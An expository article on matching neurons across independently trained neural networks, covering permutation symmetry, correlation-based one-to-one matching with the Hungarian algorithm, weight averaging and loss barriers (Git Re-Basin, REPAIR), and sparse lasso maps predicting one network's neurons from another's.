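# Matching Individual Neurons Across Neural Networks: Correlation Pairing and Linearly Representable Subsets

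## Comparing neurons in two trained networks

An artificial neural network is a function built from simple units called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into a single number and passes it to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which set how strongly each neuron responds to each of its inputs, until the network does its task well. The weights start at random values, and two networks of the same design trained on the same data from different starting weights usually perform about equally well. Li, Yosinski and colleagues, in *Convergent Learning* (2015), were apparently the first to ask directly whether such networks also learn the same internal features. They trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights, and each ranked the correct label first on between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation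 images. Such networks have different weights despite their similar scores. To tell whether their neurons also differ, we first have to decide what would make a neuron in one network "the same" as a neuron in another.

### Layers, neurons and seeds

In an ordinary, fully connected layer a neuron receives the outputs h₁, …, hₙ of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and sends the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A very common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(t) = max{t, 0}. The neuron's output is then

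ReLU(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b).

Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map plus a constant, and depth would buy nothing.

Many image networks use convolutional layers, in which a small set of weights slides across the image and does the same calculation at every position. The resulting grid of outputs is called a channel, and researchers who match neurons usually count each channel as one neuron. In the networks that Li and colleagues trained, the first layer has 96 channels of 55 × 55 positions each, so it counts as 96 neurons rather than 290,400. Channels are awkward to compare because each one produces many values per image, and researchers have handled this differently. Li and colleagues treated each position in each image as a separate response of the channel. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*,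 kept only the value at the centre of the grid, so the later steps need far less computing.

The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two different seeds give two independently trained networks.

### Why a neuron's number means nothing

It would be convenient to compare neuron 5 in one network with neuron 5 in the other. But a neuron's place in its layer has no effect on what the network computes. Take a layer of two neurons that receives a single number x, followed by an output y:

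h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(−x + 3), y = 4h₁ − h₂.

At x = 2 the neurons give 3 and 1, and y = 4·3 − 1 = 11. Now swap the neurons, so that the first computes ReLU(−x + 3) and the second ReLU(2x − 1), and let each keep its outgoing weight. The output becomes y = −h₁ + 4h₂ = −1 + 4·3 = 11, and the two versions agree at every other x as well, since they add the same two terms in a different order. (Swapping the neurons but leaving the outgoing weights behind would give 4·1 − 3 = 1, a different function.)

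The argument works for any width. If neuron j has incoming weights w_j, bias b_j and outgoing weights a_j, the next layer receives the sum over j of a_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j), and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this the permutation symmetry of the layer. A layer of 96 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁰ orderings, all of which compute the same function. In a deep network one can reorder each hidden layer separately, and *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) notes that the same holds for the channels of a convolutional layer. Only the input and output keep their order, because each position there stands for a particular pixel or class.

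Random starting weights don't favor any of these orderings, since the weights of every neuron in a layer are drawn from the same distribution. So if two seeds produce the same neuron, it may be at position 5 in one network and position 71 in the other. A difference in ordering can also change the result of averaging two networks' weights. Averaging the two-neuron layer above with a copy whose neurons are swapped gives two identical neurons, ReLU(0.5x + 1), each with outgoing weight 1.5. At x = 2, the averaged layer outputs 6, although both original layers output 11. Li and colleagues observed that directly averaging the parameters of deep networks is not effective, and suggested that finding the corresponding neurons first might help.

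Neurons in ReLU layers can also be rescaled without changing what the network computes. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times larger, but dividing its outgoing weights by 10 keeps the next layer's input the same. A neuron therefore cannot be identified by its position or the size of its output.

### Activation vectors and correlation

Neurons in two networks can be compared by their behaviour on the same inputs a₁, …, a_d. The activation vector of a neuron v is the list of its outputs on these inputs, z_v = (z_v(a₁), …, z_v(a_d)). In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) prefer this vector to the list of the neuron's weights because it describes the neuron as an input-output function and takes account of which inputs actually occur. Weights would also be a poor basis for comparison because those of a third-layer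 neuron, for example, refer to the neurons of the second layer, whose order is arbitrary.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two activation vectors rise and fall together. Subtract from each vector its own mean, divide each by its length, and multiply the two entry by entry and add. The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose four images produce these outputs:

- neuron u: (0, 1, 2, 5)
- neuron v: (1, 3, 5, 11)
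- neuron w: (0, 2, 1, 5)
- neuron t: (3, 0, 0, 1)

Subtracting u's mean of 2 gives (−2, −1, 0, 3), and subtracting w's mean gives (−2, 0, −1, 3). Each centered vector has squared length 14, and their dot product is 13, so the correlation is 13/14, or about 0.93. Neuron v equals 2u + 1. Its correlation with u is 1 because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number does not change correlation. Neuron t's correlation with u is about −0.33. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of a neuron's activity.

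### Linear combinations and spans

Correlation compares neurons in pairs, but a neuron in one network may have no single counterpart in the other and still be recoverable from several of its neurons together. A linear combination of vectors multiplies each vector by a number and adds the results. For example, if p = (1, 0, 1) and q = (0, 1, 1), then 2p + 3q = (2, 3, 5) is a linear combination of p and q. The span of p and q is the set of all their linear combinations. Here, it is the plane of three-dimensional vectors whose third entry is the sum of the first two.

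The vector (2, 3, 5) lies in that plane, so a linear combination of p and q reproduces it exactly. But its correlation is only 0.19 with p and 0.76 with q, so a researcher looking for a single partner would find a mediocre match.

Most vectors lie outside the span. The distance from a vector to the span is the length of the gap between the vector and the nearest point of the span. For s = (1, 1, 5), the nearest point is 2p + 2q = (2, 2, 4), so the gap is (1, 1, −1) and its length is √3, about 1.73. A neuron with larger activations has a longer activation vector, so it makes sense to divide this distance by the length of s, which is √27. This gives a relative error of one third.

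Conversely, two neurons can correlate perfectly but have different spans. The neurons u and v above correlate perfectly, but v is not a multiple of u because of the added 1. The distance from v to the span of u is about 11% of v's length.

Spans matter because each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the current layer's activations. Wang and colleagues point out that if a group of neurons X in one network and a group Y in another have activation vectors with the same span, a later neuron could form the same weighted sums from Y as from X on these inputs, using different weights. In that sense, the two groups supply the same information.

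A comparison of spans needs more inputs than neurons, preferably many more. With only three inputs, three activation vectors span all of three-dimensional space if none is a linear combination of the others, so every possible neuron lies in their span. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proved the general version in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019): a similarity measure that invertible linear maps don't change gives the same score to any two layers whose activation vectors span the whole space, however different the layers are.

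### Three degrees of sameness

Let X be the matrix of a layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Let Y be the corresponding matrix for the other network, and suppose for simplicity that the two layers have equal width. The criteria for calling the layers the same can be stricter or looser.

X and Y are equal up to reordering if Y = XP, where P is a permutation matrix. P only reorders columns, so every neuron has an exact match in the other network. They are equal up to a rotation if Y = XQ, where Q rotates or reflects the cloud of points without stretching it (QᵀQ = I). They are equal up to a linear map if Y = XA for any invertible matrix A, which may also stretch and shear the cloud. The table applies one example of each to the layer made of p and q.

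| Layer | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Distance between inputs 1 and 2 | Distance between inputs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Reordered | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | (0.71, 0.71, 1.41) | (−0.71, 0.71, 0) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Linear map | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) | 2.24 | 3.16 |

Rotation keeps every distance between inputs but mixes the neurons, so the new neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the old ones. The linear map changes even the order of the distances, since input 1 starts nearer to input 3 and ends nearer to input 2. All four layers still have the same span. Kapoor and colleagues describe the three levels as similarity of representational form (single neurons), of geometric shape, and of information content.

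The levels are nested. Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that a permutation matrix is a special kind of rotation matrix. A rotation is in turn a special kind of linear map. Two layers with the same neurons must therefore have the same geometry, and two layers with the same geometry must have the same span, but neither implication holds in reverse. This makes a one-to-one match between neurons the strictest notion of similarity that Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) consider in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) draw a related distinction between "strong" alignment, where neurons match up after reordering and rescaling, and "weak" alignment, where an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) carries one layer into the other.

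Methods that pair neurons by correlation test whether two layers contain the same neurons, possibly in a different order and with different scales and offsets. Several of the most popular similarity measures cannot test for this. Procrustes distance, for example, is computed after finding the rotation that best aligns one layer's activations with the other's, so it is the same whether or not any individual neurons match. Linear regression from one whole layer to the other tests whether the layers are the same up to a linear map.

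Wang and colleagues introduced a search for subsets of neurons that can represent each other, which falls between these. It allows any linear map between matching subsets, but the subsets must consist of actual neurons, so the result still depends on the axes. Suppose one layer consists of neurons p and r, the other of p and r′, and r lies outside the span of p and r′. The two copies of p match exactly. Rotating the first layer by 45° turns its neurons into two mixtures of p and r. The other layer can express neither mixture, so the match disappears, although the geometry of the first layer has not changed.

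Researchers disagree about the level at which two networks' representations should count as the same. One argument for treating them as the same up to an invertible linear map is that the next layer can undo the map. If the activations change from X to XA, changing the following weights from W to A⁻¹W leaves XW unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such maps affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different initializations develop similar directions of large variation. A measure that ignores stretching discards this information, so they favour treating representations as the same up to rotation. Khosla and Williams object that this still leaves something out, because ReLU acts on each axis separately. Reordering the axes before or after ReLU gives the same result, but rotating them before or after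 generally does not. The axes might therefore be special, and only a neuron-level comparison could detect this.

### What interpretability has at stake

One long-standing approach to interpreting a trained network is to explain what its individual neurons do. Researchers have reported neurons in language models that respond to punctuation, grammatical number or sentiment, and have disabled some of them to check that the corresponding ability suffers. An explanation of a neuron carries over to a second network only if that neuron recurs there; otherwise researchers have to start again with every new seed. If only the span of a group of neurons recurs, findings about the group as a whole carry over, but the individual neurons are specific to one training run.

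De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, explain why it matters whether a layer's axes are arbitrary. If they are wholly arbitrary, studying single neurons reveals nothing that studying random directions in the same space would not. If they are not, methods whose results don't change under rotation miss real structure. The paper also distinguishes the claim that a neuron recurs across independently trained systems from the claim that it corresponds to something a person can name. The first can be tested without knowing what the neuron means, while the second requires an outside standard of meaning.

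The claims are logically independent, though there is some evidence that they go together. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) reports that when Gurnee and colleagues compared five independently trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, only 1–5% of neurons met their threshold for being universal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that these neurons tended to correspond to interpretable features. But a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things, as many do, isn't necessarily arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues point out that it may still respond more selectively to particular information than a random mixture of neurons would. It could even respond to the same unrelated things in every trained version of the network.

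## Pairing neurons one to one by correlation

Li and colleagues used the correlations between individual neurons to pair up whole layers. Their four networks follow AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. In the original AlexNet, channels in conv2, conv4 and conv5 received input from only half of the previous layer, so that the network could run on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed this split because they wanted any grouping among the neurons to come from training. They trained the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reached accuracies close to the original's 59.3%.

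### Building the correlation matrix

The method starts by running both networks on the same images and recording every neuron's output. Li and colleagues used the whole ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images. They counted each position of a channel as a separate response, so a conv1 channel gives 3,025 values per image, and its activation vector has about 151 million entries. They compared neurons only within the same layer, so each layer has its own correlation matrix, whose entry c_ij is the correlation between neuron i of the first network and neuron j of the second. This matrix is 96 × 96 for conv1 and 384 × 384 for conv3.

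Correlation ignores scale, which matters in practice. One conv2 channel in the first network responds to horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8, while similar channels in two of the other networks average 27.2 and 26.9. A measure that depended on scale could easily fail to match these channels.

### Semi-matching and one-to-one matching

Suppose each layer has only three neurons, with these correlations:

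| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Semi-matching pairs each neuron of the first network with its most correlated neuron in the second, so it takes the largest number in each row. Both x₁ and x₂ get y₁, x₃ gets y₂, and y₃ is left unpaired. The average correlation is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.80. The result also depends on which network we start from. If we start from the second, y₁ gets x₁, y₂ and y₃ both get x₃, and the average is 0.67.

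One-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once and maximizes the total correlation. Of the six possible pairings, the best joins x₁ to y₁, x₂ to y₃ and x₃ to y₂, for a total of 1.8 and an average of 0.60. In this pairing, x₂ correlates at only 0.2 with its partner, although it correlates at 0.8 with y₁. Pairing x₂ with y₁ instead would lower the total to 1.6, because x₁ has no other good partner.

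Li and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real networks. In their hypothetical example, one network uses six filters to cover a subspace of human faces, and the other covers the same subspace with five. Five of the six filters can pair with their nearest counterparts, but the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated neuron. When Li and colleagues clustered the neurons of both networks, they found a similar mismatch, with four conv2 channels in one network and three in the other responding to green objects.

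A poor one-to-one partner is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unique to its network. Semi-matching avoids this problem but can overstate how similar two layers are. If a layer consisted of 96 near-copies of one neuron, a single good counterpart in the other network would give all 96 a high correlation, however different the other neurons in that network's layer were. One-to-one matching also requires layers of equal width.

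### Solving the assignment problem

Three neurons in each network can be paired in six ways, but 96 can be paired in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways, far too many to try. Repeatedly taking the largest remaining correlation is faster, but it can miss the pairing with the highest total. For example, if the rows of the correlation matrix are (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1), taking 0.9 first leaves 0.1 for the other pair, for a total of 1.0, while the alternative pairing gives 1.6.

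Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. In its usual form, each worker has a value in each job, and the goal is to assign a different worker to each job so that the total value is as high as possible. Li and colleagues say they use the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, but that algorithm is for unweighted graphs. It finds the largest possible set of links in which no two share an endpoint, and it ignores how strong the links are. In a correlation matrix every neuron has a link to every neuron of the other network, so Hopcroft–Karp could not distinguish between the 10¹⁵⁰ pairings. The problem requires a weighted algorithm. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, treat the same objective as an assignment problem and point to the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. Although Li and colleagues name the wrong algorithm, they correctly define the matching as the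 pairing with the largest total correlation.

The Hungarian algorithm works by lowering an upper bound until some pairing reaches it. It gives each neuron a number, chosen so that the numbers of x_i and y_j always add up to at least c_ij. No pairing can then have a total above the sum of all the numbers. Call a pair "tight" if its two numbers add up to exactly its correlation. A complete pairing made only of tight pairs reaches the bound, so it must be the best. In the example, the numbers change as follows:

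| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.8 |

Each row's number starts at its largest correlation and each column's at zero, so the sum of the numbers equals the semi-matching total. x₁ and x₂ are each tight only with y₁, which can be paired with only one of them. The algorithm therefore lowers the numbers of x₁ and x₂ and raises that of y₁ by the same amount until a new pair becomes tight. After a shift of 0.5, x₂ is also tight with y₂. But x₃ is tight only with y₂, so the three rows have tight pairs with only two columns. A further shift of 0.1 makes x₂ and y₃ tight. The tight pairs now include the complete pairing found above, and its total of 1.8 equals the sum of the numbers.

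The running time is polynomial, growing roughly as n³ for layers of n neurons. For 96 neurons, n³ is under a million, and for the 4,096 neurons in AlexNet's widest layers it is about 70 billion, which a modern computer can handle.

### How many neurons have a partner

Li and colleagues report detailed results for one pair of networks. In conv1, semi-matching and one-to-one matching choose the same partner for most neurons, especially those with high correlations. The best semi-matched pairs correlate at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Where the two methods disagree, the one-to-one partner often has a much lower correlation, as with x₂. The next table gives the share of neurons in the first network with no match above 0.5 in the second. The last column converts the shares into approximate numbers of neurons.

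| Layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because at that correlation a linear prediction of one neuron from the other explains only a quarter of its variance. Even so, only 31 of 384 neurons in conv4 pass it. Li and colleagues write that the average correlation is highest in conv1 and conv5. This fits poorly with the shares of unmatched neurons, which are lower in conv2 and conv3 than in conv5. Conv1 is the best-matched layer and conv4 the worst by either measure.

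Li and colleagues do not state which kind of matching produced the shares. If it was one-to-one matching, some of the "unmatched" neurons may have a good counterpart that was paired with another neuron. It would also help to know how often chance produces a correlation of 0.5 when each neuron has hundreds of candidates.

Li and colleagues conclude that the networks share a core of features, while each also learns rarer features that the other lacks. The photographs that most strongly activate the best-matched neurons look nearly the same in both networks, which supports the claim of a shared core. The claim that each network learns features the other lacks is less certain, because a neuron without a single counterpart may still be predictable from several neurons in the other network. Li and colleagues went on to test this possibility.

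### Could correlation be missing partners?

Correlation measures only linear relationships. If x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y = x², their correlation is 0 even though x determines y completely. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

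where the sum runs over all pairs of values a and b, p(a, b) is how often they occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs. If X and Y are independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b) and the result is 0. For x and x² above it is 0.92 bits.

To estimate mutual information, Li and colleagues drew 60,000 random activation samples and sorted each neuron's values into bins holding 5% each, with an extra bin for the many values near zero. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs were the same as under correlation, and the results looked similar overall, so they judged correlation adequate. However, they illustrate the comparison only for conv1 and conv2, where correlation already finds many good partners. This is weaker evidence that correlation is adequate in conv4, where undetected nonlinear partners would matter most.

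### Reordering neurons to average two networks

Researchers later used matching to put two networks' neurons in the same order before averaging their weights, as Li and colleagues had suggested. Reordering the neurons this way restores the correct output when the earlier two-neuron layer is averaged with its swapped copy.

For independently trained networks no reordering makes the weights identical, but the average might still perform well. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that it usually does for sufficiently wide networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, once their neurons are in a suitable order. Researchers test this with the loss barrier. Let L(θ) be the loss (the error that training tries to minimize) of a network with weights θ. The barrier between θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest value, over all mixing proportions α from 0 to 1, of

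L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)].

A barrier near zero means that every weighted average of the two networks performs about as well as they do.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, compared three ways of finding the order. One of them, activation matching, closely resembles Li and colleagues' method. It reorders the second network's neurons to minimize the sum of squared differences between paired activation vectors. Reordering does not change the vectors' lengths, so this is equivalent to maximizing the sum of their dot products, which is again an assignment problem for each layer. Unlike correlations, dot products give more weight to neurons with large activations, but Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well.

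Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order that brings the two networks' weights as close together as possible. In the first layer, this means pairing neurons with similar incoming weights. In later layers the incoming weights refer to the neurons of the previous layer, whose order is also unknown, so the layers depend on each other. With W_ℓ for the weights of layer ℓ and P_ℓ for its reordering, the quantity to maximize is

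⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_LᴮP_{L−1}ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so nobody knows a fast algorithm that always solves it. Their approximation holds every layer's order fixed except one, which leaves an ordinary assignment problem, solves it, and moves to another layer until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes, but it may stop at an order that is not the best.

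The third method, the straight-through estimator, searches directly for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It found the best orders but needed far more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier for simple networks trained on handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it for very wide ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The barrier fell by only 67% on ImageNet, and it remained for narrow networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks after reordering. It also reports that when the order found after training is applied to the two networks' random starting weights, the average of those weights performs above chance without any training.

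### What successful averaging shows about the pairs

Paired neurons can differ even when the barrier is low. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically correlate at only about 0.4, below even Li and colleagues' lenient threshold. They also showed how averaging such neurons reduces variance. If two neurons have equal variance and correlation r, their average has (1 + r)/2 times that variance. At r = 0.4 this is 0.7, a loss of 30% in a single layer. The loss tends to grow with depth, and in the last layers of some networks the variance fell more than tenfold, so the neurons hardly responded to differences between images.

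REPAIR, Jordan and colleagues' remedy, rescales each neuron in the averaged network to restore its normal mean and spread. For a pair of ResNet18 networks with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it raised the averaged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from under 1% to 56.5%, still about 20 percentage points below the original networks. Jordan and colleagues attribute Ainsworth and colleagues' success without this step to the layer normalization in the latter's ResNets, which rescales activations separately for each input. With the same matching method and eight times the normal width, averaged networks reached 90.3% with layer normalization and 32.3% with the more usual batch normalization. The barrier therefore depends on the network's design as well as the quality of the pairs.

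Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that weight matching reduced the distance between networks' weights by about 7% for two convolutional networks and by 18–20% for simpler ones, too little to explain the low barriers. They explain the barriers using singular value decomposition, which splits a layer's weight matrix into components that each map one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Networks from different seeds have components of nearly equal strength but different directions. Weight matching mainly aligns the strongest components, which have the most effect on the output. Activation matching does much the same.

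However, the straight-through estimator produced similarly low barriers with almost none of this alignment, and it barely changed the distance between the convolutional networks' weights. So two quite different pairings of the same neurons can both allow the networks to be averaged. At most one of these pairings can be the true correspondence, so a low barrier is not enough to identify it.

In very wide networks, averaging can succeed without any matching. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged VGG-11 image networks at 16 times their normal width. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points with the neurons in their original order and by 7.0 after weight matching. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the drops were 2.7 and 5.1 points. Putting the neurons in a random order also did little harm.

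Averaging the two networks' weights works even when their neurons don't match, because most neurons in these networks are almost silent and the active ones mostly occupy different positions. Suppose an active neuron in one network shares its position with a silent neuron whose weights are all zero. Averaging halves the active neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so it contributes a quarter of what it did before. If this happens throughout a one-hidden-layer network, the output is a quarter of the sum of the two original outputs, so the highest-scoring class is the same as in that sum.

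This finding depends on strong weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero. With a much weaker penalty, large barriers returned. In Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, averaging without reordering also worked badly, so matching helped there. Even when a barrier is high, a good order may exist that the search missed, since a ResNet50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible orders.

### More than two networks, and the position in 2026

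If neuron 5 in network A corresponds to neuron 9 in B, and neuron 9 in B to neuron 40 in C, then neuron 5 in A should correspond to neuron 40 in C. Matching each pair of networks separately does not guarantee this. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence so far supports only the weak claim that any two networks can be connected after reordering their neurons, where the order may differ from pair to pair. It offers first evidence that a single order per network may be enough, since loss barriers among three networks shrink as width increases.

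Ainsworth and colleagues' procedure for many networks repeatedly aligns one network with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that an average of unaligned networks is a poor target because it may itself perform badly, so it merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) maps all the networks into a shared space, so that the correspondences agree by construction and no network serves as the reference. Crisostomi treats this as a separate problem from merging models fine-tuned from the same trained model. Those models start with their neurons in the same order, so they need matching much less.

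Matching independently trained networks remains an open problem. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, apply matching to neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights and can render it from any viewpoint. Working from input to output, their method uses the Hungarian algorithm to propose a pairing for each layer but applies it only gradually, so that an early mistake is less likely to spread. They trained networks from two seeds on each of eight scenes and rendered images from the averaged weights. The table gives the image quality in decibels, where an increase of 10 decibels means one tenth the squared error.

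| Reordering before averaging | Needs input data | Image quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | No | 11.1 |
| Horioka and colleagues | No | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | Yes | 16.2 |

Activation matching, the closest of these methods to what Li and colleagues did in 2015, still gives the best result when data are available. Horioka and colleagues also tested the methods on shuffled copies of a single network, where the correct pairing is known. Weight matching and their own method both paired every neuron correctly. Separately trained networks therefore seem harder to match mainly because many of their neurons may have no exact counterpart.

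## Predicting one neuron from a few in the other network

One-to-one matching predicts one layer's activations Y from the other's activations X as XP, where P is a permutation matrix. To test whether several neurons of one network can together predict a neuron of the other, Li and colleagues replaced P with an unrestricted square matrix W, which they call a mapping layer. Its entry w_ij is the weight of neuron i of the first network in the prediction of neuron j of the second.

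An unrestricted W can use every neuron of the first network to predict each neuron of the second. To favour predictions from only a few, Li and colleagues trained W to minimize

‖Y − XW‖² + λ Σ |w_ij|.

The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets how strongly this penalty counts. Statisticians call this method the lasso. Li and colleagues first gave every channel a mean of zero and the same spread, since otherwise the most active channels would dominate the error.

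### How the penalty removes weights

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the predicting neurons are uncorrelated with each other and every neuron has unit variance. If the error term is half the average squared error, the objective splits into a separate part for each weight,

½(w_i − c_i)² + λ|w_i|,

plus a constant, where c_i is predictor i's correlation with the target. For positive w_i, the slope of this expression is w_i − c_i + λ, which reaches zero at w_i = c_i − λ. If c_i is smaller than λ, the slope is positive for every positive weight, so the best weight is exactly zero. The table shows what happens to a target that correlates at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 with three neurons.

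| λ | Weights | Predictors left | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 2 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 1 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100% |

Raising λ therefore moves the map from dense towards a single predictor per neuron, and then to no predictors at all. The single-predictor map resembles semi-matching more than one-to-one matching, because two target neurons can keep the same predictor. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights. At λ = 0.5 the remaining predictor has a weight of 0.3, whereas a weight of 0.8 would leave only 36% of the variance unexplained.

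### How many predictors a neuron needs

Li and colleagues report the following average prediction losses after 4,500 training steps.

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻² | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
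| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

In conv1, a penalty of 10⁻³ sets most weights to zero but hardly changes the loss. Li and colleagues preferred a somewhat stronger penalty of 10⁻²·⁶, which leaves an average of 4.7 predictors out of 96 and gives a loss of 0.235. In conv2, the 10⁻³ penalty leaves an average of 2.5 predictors out of 256. They conclude that one or a few neurons are enough to predict each neuron in these layers.

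"Enough" here means nearly as good as the dense map, which may not be very good itself. Li and colleagues don't report what loss a useless map would get, but the scaling of the channels and the losses under the heaviest penalties both suggest about 0.5. If so, the dense conv1 map leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, the conv1 map with 4.7 predictors leaves nearly half, and the conv2 map with 2.5 predictors leaves almost 80%. The low average in conv2 could also include neurons with no predictors, since the penalty removes every weak one.

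A good prediction doesn't guarantee that the predictors respond to the same things as the target either, because weights can be negative. Prince, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, showed this with human brain scans. They took the 100 most face-selective and the 100 most scene-selective neurons from one layer of an AlexNet, and used each set to predict activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds mainly to faces. The two sets predicted it equally well, even with an L1 penalty. When Prince and colleagues allowed only positive weights, accuracy fell sharply for the scene neurons but stayed about the same for the face neurons. Li and colleagues did not restrict their weights to positive values.

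### The deeper layers

In conv3 to conv5, the errors were high even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different representations in these layers or the training had found a poor W, and they did not analyze these layers further.

Their losses suggest that poor training is at least part of the answer. A map trained without a penalty can use the same weights as any penalized map, so its lowest achievable error cannot be higher. Yet in all five layers the loss is lower with a penalty of 10⁻⁴ than with no penalty, and in conv5 even the heaviest penalty gives a lower loss than none. Overfitting could produce this pattern, but it is unlikely in conv5, where W has 65,536 weights and every image supplies 169 positions to learn from.

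Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, blame poor local minima, solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. This can't be quite right, because the objective is convex and so any local minimum is global. Slow convergence is a likelier explanation. Their remedy, which works in either case, is to compute W directly. Without a penalty, the best W is given exactly by X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X (a generalization of the inverse to matrices that have none).

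Csiszárik and colleagues instead judged their maps by feeding the mapped activations of one network into the remaining layers of the other and measuring the accuracy of the combination. In a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the exact solution did fairly well in almost every layer, though accuracy collapsed in some layers of other networks. When they added an L1 penalty to make the maps sparse, accuracy dropped drastically once about 80–90% of the weights were zero. In the network's widest layers, which have 64 channels, that still leaves roughly 6 to 13 predictors per neuron. Maps trained to preserve the second network's output tolerated more zeros. They conclude that the relationship between two representations is "typically not of a combinatorial nature", so a list of which neurons go with which would leave out much of it.

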